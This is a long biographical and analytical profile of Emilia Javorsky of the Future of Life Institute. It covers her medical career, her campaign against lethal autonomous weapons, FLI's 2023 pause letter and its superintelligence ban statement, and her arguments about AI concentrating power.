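# Emilia Javorsky on autonomous weapons, an AI pause and superintelligence

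## Emilia Javorsky's career and her role at the Future of Life Institute

Emilia Javorsky is a physician-scientist and a public advocate on the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). She directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns, makes grants and advises governments on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. Her first cause in this field was a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each target. She later signed FLI's call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and worked on the danger that AI will concentrate power. In 2026 she published a long essay disputing the claim that superintelligent AI will cure cancer.

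### Medical training and inventions

Javorsky earned her first degree at Columbia University and a master's in public health at Boston University, then went to medical school at the University of Massachusetts, graduating in 2014. She also did postdoctoral research at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Emilia Javorsky*, a speaker profile from Long Now Boston.

In January 2017 she was a research fellow there and at Harvard Medical School, in the laboratory of the physician Rox Anderson, when Forbes put her on its "30 Under 30" list for healthcare. UMass Medical School reported in *SOM alum Emilia Javorsky on Forbes ‘30 Under 30’ list* (2017) that Forbes chose her for a coolant she had developed with a colleague, Lilit Garibyan. The coolant removes fat from a chosen part of the body in a minimally invasive procedure. The school mentioned possible uses in type 2 diabetes and sleep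 apnea, and said researchers were also looking at it for some kinds of nerve pain.

Javorsky has worked in companies as well as laboratories. According to the Wyss Institute's *Emilia Javorsky, M.D., M.P.H*, she co-founded Sundaily, a skin-health business, and was its chief scientific officer until its sale in 2020. The profile also says she leads translational research, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments, at Arctic Fox Biomedical. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether she still does that work in 2026. At the Wyss, Harvard's institute for biologically inspired engineering, she belongs to the "Mentor Hive", a group of investors, founders and regulatory experts who advise research teams on starting companies. She advises on medical devices, the design of clinical trials and animal studies, and early validation. Her Future of Life Institute staff biography, *Emilia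 Javorsky MD, MPH*, calls her "a scientist and mentor" at the Wyss, but the Wyss itself describes only the mentoring.

This background supports some of her later arguments better than others. She knows first-hand how a therapy gets from idea to patient, including the trials and regulatory paperwork, and her cancer essay relies heavily on that knowledge. Her own products, though, concerned fat, skin and nerve pain, not tumours. Her biographies list no training in machine learning, international law or military affairs, but she has usually written about weapons with people who have some of that expertise.

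### From biosecurity to autonomous weapons to FLI

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Javorsky dates her turn to AI to 2017. By then, she writes, many people in biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing dangerous outbreaks, were thinking about risks from AI, and biosecurity overlapped with her public health work. She says she wanted AI to advance human progress and wanted to be sure that "we're not taking on risk without benefits". She was recalling this nine years later, but her account fits the records from the time. The medical school's article of January 2017 is only about medicine, and by March 2019 she was campaigning in public.

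Javorsky campaigned through a group named Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, which had an address in Watertown, Massachusetts. On 13 March 2019, health professionals published an open letter calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted the letter and checked the signatures. FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019) lists Javorsky as the contact, and she signed it as director of Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons. She has the same title in the BMJ, the British medical journal, where Javorsky, Tegmark and Helfand made the medical case for a ban that spring in *Lethal autonomous weapons*. In April 2019, FLI introduced her as the group's founder in a podcast episode, *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* None of her biographies gives the year she founded the group.

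There is also no firm date for her move to FLI. The *FLI March 2019 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), published in April, identified the physicist Max Tegmark as "of FLI" and Javorsky as "of Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons", even though she was then handling correspondence for a letter on FLI's site. In the *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, Jones (2021) described her as leading FLI's policy and advocacy on autonomous weapons. She therefore probably moved between those two dates, after a period of working with FLI.

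Long Now Boston gives Javorsky a third title at FLI, "Director of Grants & Multistakeholder Engagements", in a profile that must date from 2020 or later because it mentions the sale of her company. It is unclear whether she held this post before, after or alongside the weapons work. The UN uses "multistakeholder" for processes that include companies, researchers and civil groups alongside governments. FLI hosted such a consultation on AI and the promotion of peace in September 2020, as part of a UN plan for digital cooperation, according to FLI's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022).

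FLI launched the Futures program in 2023. She was its director by the time of the 2024 Future of Life Award, when FLI quoted her under that title, but the month she took over is not on record. She kept some involvement in her earlier subject, autonomous weapons, and an FLI photograph shows her at a panel of the 2024 Vienna conference on the issue.

### What FLI is and who pays for it

FLI began in 2014 and is legally a Pennsylvania nonprofit. Tegmark, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is its chief executive. FLI's stated aim is to steer powerful new technologies towards uses that benefit life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) divides its work into policy, communications, grantmaking and futures.

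The policy staff lobby and advise. They worked for years on the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, and backed a California safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year. FLI also convenes outside experts to grade AI companies on safety, and published the latest grades, covering nine companies, in July 2026. It makes films and podcasts and buys advertising. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign began in five American states in early 2026 and has a budget of up to $8 million, according to FLI's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026).

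FLI's other teams mostly try to stop something or slow it down, while Javorsky's Futures program looks for ways to reach good futures. Its staff complain that stories of technological dystopia are common and plausible hopeful ones are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Futures* describes their method, which is to imagine possible futures through storytelling, forecasting, scenario planning and worldbuilding (writing a detailed, consistent account of a future world), look for a path from here to the good ones, and then work out which policies, decisions and institutions that path would need. FLI lists four people on the team, including Javorsky and a liaison to American faith groups. Their projects have included a 2023 film on AI and nuclear weapons, which FLI mentions in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), work with religious communities, and grants for research on concentrated power.

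Most of FLI's money has come from a few very large donors. Elon Musk provided seed funding for its first AI safety grant program soon after FLI was founded, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made by far the largest gift in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry on an advocacy-run website about nonprofits, values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, though the figure depends on the assumed price of the coins. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. FLI takes no money from governments, big technology companies, or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would refuse.

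FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on its own personnel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for that year, one donor supplied 99% of revenue. The accounts do not name the donor, but it is almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director, because they list $45.2 million in grants from Lightcone and total revenue of $45.4 million. Lightcone may well hold the endowment from Buterin's gift, though FLI does not state this in either document.

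FLI says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and Buterin has publicly said much the same, as EtherWorld reported in *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also given money, has a vote as one of five board members.

FLI does not depend on funding from AI companies, so Javorsky is free to criticize their promises. But FLI is a campaigning organization with settled positions on most of the questions she writes about, and she writes as one of its program directors, so her factual claims need as much checking as a company's.

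### Superintelligence and tool AI

Much of her recent work is based on a contrast between two kinds of AI. Superintelligence, which she often shortens to ASI for "artificial superintelligence", is AI that "substantially exceeds human cognitive capability across the vast majority of domains". A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent by this definition, because it can only play chess.

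Tool AI is AI built for a defined task and used under human direction. Javorsky's best-known example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts how a protein folds. She also points to software that helps find new drugs, predicts whether a compound will be toxic or makes clinical trials more efficient. She wants AI in medicine to provide "targeted solutions for specific problems".

There is a lot of room between practical tools and superintelligence. A general-purpose language model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming, so it is not a tool for one defined task, yet a doctor can use it for a single task under close supervision. Javorsky deals with this partly by considering developers' aims. When she contrasts practical tools with "chasing ASI genies", she is comparing two ways to spend money as much as two kinds of machine. That works well enough in an essay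 about research priorities, but it would work less well in a law because the definition of superintelligence gives no measure of "substantially" and no list of domains. Somebody would have to supply both before a government could enforce the kind of prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2025 statement.

### Where she has published and spoken

Javorsky's writing on AI is almost all advocacy or commentary. Her dozen or more scientific publications are separate from it and should not be taken to give it more authority. The BMJ piece is an editorial in a medical journal, not a study. In June 2021 she wrote "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, with Tegmark, Aguirre and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted in *Stuart Russell Publishes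 Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Neither publication belongs to FLI, but FLI's leaders were among her co-authors on both pieces.

She has also made the case against autonomous weapons to general audiences. In December 2021 she appeared on the BBC programmes Click and Digital Planet, where, according to Jones, she was promoting a new FLI film. The following May she was the guest on *Killer Robots* (2022), an episode of a history podcast about warfare. The American Civil Liberties Union has also published her writing. Its author page, *News & Commentary written by Emilia Javorsky*, gives her Futures title, so the page dates from 2023 or later.

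The open letters are weaker evidence of her views, because a signature shows that she agreed with a text, not that she chose its wording or would defend every line. FLI hosted the health professionals' letter of 2019 and wrote the pause letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which she and many others signed. Her press statements are short and mostly ceremonial. In the one FLI published for its 2024 award, she praised three researchers for giving scientists and the public a vocabulary for debating technology and human values.

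The fullest sources for her views on power and superintelligence are FLI's own. FLI published the cancer essay in March 2026, without journal peer review, and then released a podcast episode about it, with chapters on data bottlenecks and the complexity of cancer. An earlier episode, *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, covers open-source AI, institutions, techno-optimism and utopia. She was talking to a colleague in both episodes, a setting better suited to explaining her position at length than to testing it.

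The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, interviewed her for an episode of its Existential Hope podcast titled *The Future of AI, Bioengineering, and Human Empathy*. Foresight is separate from FLI, but its outlook is close to that of the Futures program, so it was a friendly venue.

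## The case against autonomous weapons from medical ethics, disarmament history and film

Javorsky first made her case against autonomous weapons to doctors. By the spring of 2019, her newly formed education and advocacy group, Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, had produced the BMJ editorial and the health professionals' open letter, and she had begun testing arguments on focus groups. That year, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast said the campaign had collected more than a hundred arguments for a ban. Javorsky relied on a handful, several of them from medicine.

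### From the clinic to the battlefield

In the BMJ, Javorsky and colleagues define autonomous weapons as those that attack without any human directly supervising or taking part in the decision. The armed drones widely used at the time did not meet this definition, because a person had to approve each target and so check, "at least in theory", that the attack was lawful.

The second step in the argument is that once someone develops such weapons, factories could make them quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. The authors expect them to reach black markets, and then groups that ignore international law, as well as criminals and police forces. Without human judgement, the weapons might also hit civilians by mistake, and it would be unclear who was responsible. The authors add that the weapons will grow more lethal with use, as their learning algorithms take in more data. This is the weakest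 claim in the piece, since an army that wants predictable weapons would test the software and then freeze it, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

The paper also appeals to doctors, who it says had been "conspicuously absent" from the debate on autonomous weapons, even though the World Medical Association and the American Medical Association both support total bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Doctors also had relevant experience, because AI was arriving in their own work. In June 2018 the American Medical Association adopted its first policy on AI, choosing the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist clinicians, not replace them. A human can allow for ambiguity, odd cases and weak data. The paper argues that if doctors insist on human judgment in treating patients, it is hard to justify handing over decisions to kill. On the podcast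 Javorsky called the contrast "quite absurd".

This argument works well for embarrassing doctors into joining the campaign, but its force as an argument about weapons depends on why medical decisions need a human. If the reason is that today's algorithms make mistakes, the rule lasts only until they improve. American regulators had already made an exception in April 2018, when they authorised a device that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. The same reasoning would permit a weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers do. But if the reason is that a person must answer for a decision about life and death, the rule would still apply however good the software became.

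Javorsky holds this second view too. The open letter on the Future of Life Institute site calls autonomous weapons "morally abhorrent" and says the decision to kill should never be ceded to algorithms. Many people share this moral premise, but clinical experience can't establish it. The letter's page shows 276 signatures, which is few given that Javorsky defined the health community as anyone whose first principle is to do no harm, from nurses and social workers to biomedical researchers. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group, signed as an organization.

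### What earlier weapons bans achieved

Javorsky and her co-authors credit doctors with "a key role" in existing weapons bans. On the podcast she explained that doctors had shown the world what chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and landmines, did to people. She conceded that a campaign to prevent a weapon has no victims to point to, and that doctors therefore cannot contribute the kind of evidence that made them persuasive before.

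The editorial's main example is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. It gives much of the credit to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which worked with the Red Cross and other health bodies. Helfand was co-president of the group and co-wrote the article the editorial cites in support. The account is still broadly fair, since the group won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 and later launched the campaign that won it in 2017. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it is little evidence that doctors can get states to give up a weapon they want.

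Javorsky also argues that a ban would protect the good uses of AI. She said in 2019 that society could lose cures and scientific insights to a backlash unless people stigmatize the unacceptable uses. She cites biology as a precedent because she believes the ban on biological weapons kept it a force for good.

The Soviet Union's record is difficult to reconcile with that claim. It helped create the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s, then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin didn't admit the truth until 1992. The convention has no inspection system that could have exposed the programme earlier.

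The secrecy is some evidence in Javorsky's favour. Soviet leaders hid the work partly because the ban had made it shameful, and most biologists elsewhere could build careers without going near weapons. It is less clear how much of this the treaty caused, since the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when its military saw limited use for them. Small autonomous drones, by contrast, are plainly useful to armies, and cheating on a ban would be even easier to hide, because a piloted drone may need only a software update to become autonomous.

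### Choosing victims by software

When the podcast host asked which single argument had pushed her into the campaign, Javorsky chose the ability to target selected groups at scale. She feared weapons of mass destruction "that can pick and choose who to target". Unlike a nuclear bomb, which kills whoever is nearby, a swarm of drones with facial recognition or location data could kill the members of one community and leave their neighbours alone. She said medicine had taught her how much bias enters decisions by accident, whereas people would build selection into these weapons on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's list of arguments accompanying the episode adds perceived ethnicity, dress and place of worship as possible criteria.

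Autonomous weapons let a small group attack on a large scale because they don't need operators. A thousand simultaneous attacks by remote-controlled drones need about a thousand willing pilots, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Without pilots, the limit is how many drones the group can get.

Human control alone, however, is not much protection. In 2025 UN investigators found that Russian drone operators had hunted civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region and the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. Those operators could see whom they were attacking. So a rule requiring human control would not stop a government that wants to kill civilians and can recruit people to do it. But it would deny that government a way to do so with far fewer accomplices, which is probably the best version of Javorsky's argument.

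### The 2019 deadline

Javorsky told the podcast that prevention is easier than treatment, and that the world had "maybe a few months to a year" to prevent an arms race. After that, she said, contracts, lobbies and military interests would support the weapons, and they are so cheap that nobody could make them "unexist". She wanted a global agreement by the end of 2019 that such weapons were immoral. Otherwise, she said, "the opportunity for prevention may be over". The host recorded the episode at the UN in Geneva during talks on these weapons, though Javorsky seems to have joined remotely.

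The year ended without that agreement. Within two years she and her colleagues believed that what they feared had happened. In a June 2021 IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in Tangermann's *Academics*, a report for the technology site Futurism, they wrote that "the red line of autonomous targeting of humans has now been crossed". They wanted countries to stop using the weapons at once and to sign a treaty against them. They expected autonomous weapons to become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker who needs no human supervisors can launch vast numbers.

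Their evidence was a UN report on the war in Libya. It described Kargu-2 drones, made in Turkey and weighing about 14 pounds, which their users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But a drone can fly its last stretch without a link after a person has chosen the target. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was more careful, writing in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that it was "impossible to say" whether the strike had crossed the threshold. That depended on how much of the attack the drones could carry out and how well they could tell targets apart.

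Five years later, that statement still looks premature. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon used directly against people. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans.

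The head of the ICRC's arms unit said in the same report that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield and in a wider range of settings, which increases the danger to civilians. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* lists Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf as places where forces have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance. According to Scientific American, some munitions compare what their sensors detect with stored profiles of tanks, radars and human beings. Outsiders who see only the wreckage can rarely tell whether a person or a program made the final choice, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there have been none.

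Javorsky's deadline was therefore wrong if she meant that a ban would be pointless after 2019. Governments are still negotiating over weapons that target people, and a ban on those could have an effect. Her prediction about the arms race was more accurate. Armies and manufacturers now have a large stake in these systems, which has made agreement harder.

### The two Slaughterbots films

FLI released the first *Slaughterbots* film in November 2017, during UN meetings on autonomous weapons. In it, a fictional chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face, flies up to it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Terrorists soon get the drones, and mass killings follow. Russell appears at the end and asks viewers to join the campaign.

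Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, thought the film *Slaughterbots* worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. In an article that his think tank, CNAS, excerpted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he accepted that the technology is feasible but objected to four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody could defend against them, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He wrote that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

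Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their FLI colleague Ariel Conn published a point-by-point reply. In his answer, summarized in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre said the two sides largely agreed about the engineering but disagreed about how governments, armies and other institutions would react to it. That seems right, and it means neither side could settle the dispute with a prototype.

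Later events count against parts of both positions. Scharre (2018) acknowledged in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that non-state groups had already launched several saturation attacks with drones within a few weeks, which counts against his fourth objection. Russia and Ukraine now build small explosive drones by the million, though people fly most of them. Defences include miles of netting over Ukrainian roads, similar to the chicken wire, but the drones still kill great numbers of people. Palm-sized drones that find and kill people by recognising their faces have not appeared on any battlefield, and terrorists have not used them to commit mass murder.

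FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, shortly before a UN review conference on autonomous weapons in December 2021. In the film, the weapons have spread from armies into civilian life, where anyone can use them to attack a particular person or group. Javorsky promoted the film in her BBC appearances. It also offers a solution, based on a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons" and those too unpredictable to control, and to limit the rest.

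A film like this can show how a series of individually plausible steps might lead to a terrible outcome, and it can draw diplomats' and voters' attention to a technology they would otherwise ignore. But it cannot show how likely each step is. The scriptwriter also decides whether the defences work, so the victims' helplessness on screen is not evidence that real people would be helpless. Scharre's four assumptions were a good way to assess the first film because people could check each one.

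### The military and legal case against a ban

Armies want autonomous weapons mainly because they keep working when radio links fail. Jamming disables a remote-controlled drone but not one that finds its own target. An autonomous drone also has no operator for the enemy to trace and attack. The war in Ukraine, where jamming is heavy, has shown both advantages in practice since Javorsky wrote her editorial. Scharre has also argued for robotic sentries and vehicles, though Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, a summary of an interview with him, also reports his view that humans should stay involved in lethal decisions as far as feasible.

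Other critics think a ban would bind only the countries that keep their word. Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, argues in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) that treaties are useful only "among the honorable", and cites Syria's use of chemical weapons. He would rather develop countermeasures. The Soviet bioweapons programme would support his case better than any example he gives. But his argument would count equally against the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which most states observe.

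Scharre raised the related problem that would-be terrorists can already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, which no treaty can prevent. A ban could at most stop governments and companies from mass-producing refined versions. Javorsky would consider that a large gain, because she fears scale and black markets, and home workshops are not very good at producing weapons in bulk or supplying those markets.

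The legal objection is that existing law is enough, because armies must already distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Russia takes this position, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most governments answer that the people who wrote those laws had human decisions in mind. A commander can obey the law only if they can foresee roughly what a weapon will do. When a machine kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable.

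The Red Cross proposal accommodates part of the military case by letting armies keep autonomous systems that shoot down missiles or attack tanks, within limits. It would prohibit those that target people. The proposal is narrower than the ban Javorsky and the health professionals asked for in 2019, and FLI was probably wise to adopt it. But tanks have crews, so somebody will still have to decide when an attack on an object counts as an attack on the people inside.

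Javorsky also wrote an article on AI and nuclear risk with Aguirre and Tegmark for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The principle of human control has been easier to agree on for nuclear weapons than for autonomous weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, although they signed no treaty and set up no way to verify compliance.

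### Where the treaty talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that thirty countries then supported a treaty, but the United States and Russia prevented any discussion of a binding one. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to agree on bans and restrictions by 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

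Governments made some progress that year. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text after talks led by the Netherlands, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The text defines the weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states supported a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

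The CCW's review conference in Geneva then ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the push for one, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. Delegates gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft "an international instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

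The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Deen's (2026) headline, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, overstates the failure, since the experts will now draft provisions that states could turn into law. But the consensus rule has not changed, and the same governments can block a binding text in 2028.

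Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving it because they feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty without the big military powers might still create some of the stigma Javorsky wants, but it would have the least effect where the weapons are most likely to appear.

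## The pause letter, concentrated power and imagined futures

The weapons campaign asked governments to agree to a ban by treaty. In March 2023 FLI tried a faster route with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Javorsky signed the letter and helped present it to the press, but she has said far more in public about how AI could concentrate power.

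### What the pause letter asked for

FLI argued in the letter that AI systems able to compete with humans could pose profound risks, and that labs were racing to build them without adequate planning. Fortune (2023) reported that labs could keep refining their existing systems during the pause, and that FLI wanted researchers to concentrate on making those systems safer, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. Meanwhile, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause.

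Little of Javorsky's own defence of the letter is on record. AAP (2023) lists her, with Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a speaker at an hour-long question session for journalists on 29 March. (The listing calls her "Director of Multistakeholder Engagements", so she took over the Futures program later.) Her answers don't seem to have been published, and she doesn't seem to have argued for the letter in any later interview. She came closest in an FLI podcast from July 2024, where she described AI companies as locked in a race and unveiling products within a day of one another. That is a reason to slow down, but she didn't offer it as a defence of the letter. Tegmark did much of the public explaining, speaking for himself and FLI.

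The letter's weakest point was enforcement. FLI wanted a "verifiable" pause but, as Fortune noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it. A lab that paused would also give a six-month advantage to every lab that didn't, including those in China. Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to the idea and doubted it could work without governments. FLI followed up in April with policy proposals that included outside audits and controls on access to the computing clusters that training requires. Inspectors can count chips, so this was a reasonable answer on verification, but it did not address rivals in countries that had not agreed to inspections.

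Other critics thought FLI was worrying about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of language models objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. They also named the concentration of power as a present harm, so Javorsky's later work is closer to theirs than the dispute over the letter suggests. Some people still consider "doomerism" another form of hype for the industry, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

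No major lab paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July, and Google released its Gemini models in December. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

### From a six-month pause to a ban

FLI's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further than the pause letter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Well over 100,000 people had signed the statement by early 2026.

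The two conditions correct a flaw in the earlier letter, whose six-month pause could have ended with nothing improved. But they are vague, whereas that letter at least compared new systems with one that existed. FLI doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, or whether a majority in an opinion poll would count as buy-in, and in which countries. A government could easily claim or deny that both conditions had been met, depending on whether it wanted to lift the ban or keep it forever.

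Politicians have since adopted the idea. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist. It has not become law. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, but his government thinks a ban is the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

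More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also asked for an option to slow down, according to a summer 2026 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. By September some of the industry's chief executives wanted a slowdown while President Trump wanted acceleration, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed legislation to slow development. Safety experts quickly objected that it would still permit dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

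A law would bind both a company and its domestic competitors, which answers much of Pichai's objection from 2023. Foreign competitors are harder to bind, which is why Sanders wants a treaty with China.

### How AI could concentrate power

Javorsky gave her fullest account of power in the July 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast. She feared that AI might let "a single private actor with no outside checks and balances" choose humanity's future. She blamed the large general-purpose systems that only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were building, but thought other kinds of AI could spread power around.

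She described several ways AI could concentrate power. The most familiar is through money, because many labs expect the winner to take nearly everything. Another is through politics, where big technology companies already lobby against rules. A third is through attention, because AI companions could "emotionally hack" their users. The most distinctive is through labour. Employers have always needed workers, who can bargain or leave. If software running on enough chips can do the same jobs, a single company could control much of the workforce.

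She said none of this requires superintelligence, because existing technology had already put society on that path. She also pointed out that a private company could create the equivalent of a surveillance state and watch people across borders.

Her evidence was weaker than her account of the mechanisms. She cited the failure to regulate social media and the discomfort that Amodei and other lab leaders had expressed about so much power in private hands. Their remarks show that they saw the danger, but not how likely it was. Her observation that rival companies match each other's products within a day also counts against her case, because it implies that no single winner has emerged. This competition gives customers some protection, since they can switch, but it protects workers less, because five companies selling replacements for them could weaken their position as much as one.

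The podcast's host asked whether power was gathering in these companies simply because people wanted what they sold. Javorsky replied that people were certainly using the products, but none of the companies yet had a viable business model. That answer was fair in 2024 but is much less convincing now. By November 2026, FLI's own newsletter was discussing Anthropic's stock market flotation. A better reply might be that people can freely choose each product and still dislike the combined result of those choices.

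### Open models and a single culture

Javorsky considers open-source AI helpful but "not sufficient" to solve this problem. Many people think it is enough, because anyone can download a model and no company controls it. She first objected to the word "open", which companies often use when they have released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but not its training data. She recommended a paper on this by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation.

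Javorsky argued mainly that the big companies would keep their lead because a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Small groups could adapt such a model but not build their own. She noted that decades of open-source software had not prevented the rise of big technology companies, and she called the belief that openness alone would fix things "power washing".

She also offered an explanation for why Meta was giving away its AI models at the time. A company gains when products used with its own become cheap, as carmakers gain from cheap petrol. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so free AI models would improve its products and hurt rivals that hoped to sell AI. Outside developers would also do some of its research for free. Releasing the models openly could also make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

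Later events support Javorsky's view of Meta. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said the company would be careful about what it made open, as one would expect if its policy of openness had always been a business tactic. The cost argument has held up less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that came close to the best American ones, so leading companies can't count on keeping their advantage. But DeepSeek is a well-funded company, not the kind of small actor Javorsky had in mind.

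She doesn't want AI models closed to the public, because academics, including safety researchers, need strong ones to study. She thinks "most things should be open" as long as they are safe. That condition conflicts with her worry about concentrated power, and she did not resolve the conflict. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so as models become more dangerous, fewer can be open by her standard, and more of the strongest stay with the companies she worries about. She would reply that nobody should build unsafe models, which leads back to a pause or a ban.

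Javorsky also worries that AI could make culture more uniform. Developers train the leading systems mainly on English text, then tune them to what a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area finds acceptable. She said image generators kept giving her the same vaguely cyberpunk or solarpunk look. "As a biologist, monocultures die," she said, meaning that a population without variety is vulnerable to a single shock.

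The analogy is suggestive but loose. One blight can kill a whole field of identical potatoes, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent threat to a culture would be. Her better point was that nobody could yet compare these systems with others built on very different data and values. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the sameness comes from the models and how much from what people ask them for.

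### Rules, incentives and the grant call

Javorsky thinks companies follow their incentives, and that institutions can change those incentives. She suggested antitrust law and strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Without liability, she said, companies take risks and leave society to bear the harm. She also raised the possibility of limiting how much computing power any one organization may use, and of public AI developed by governments or citizens' groups.

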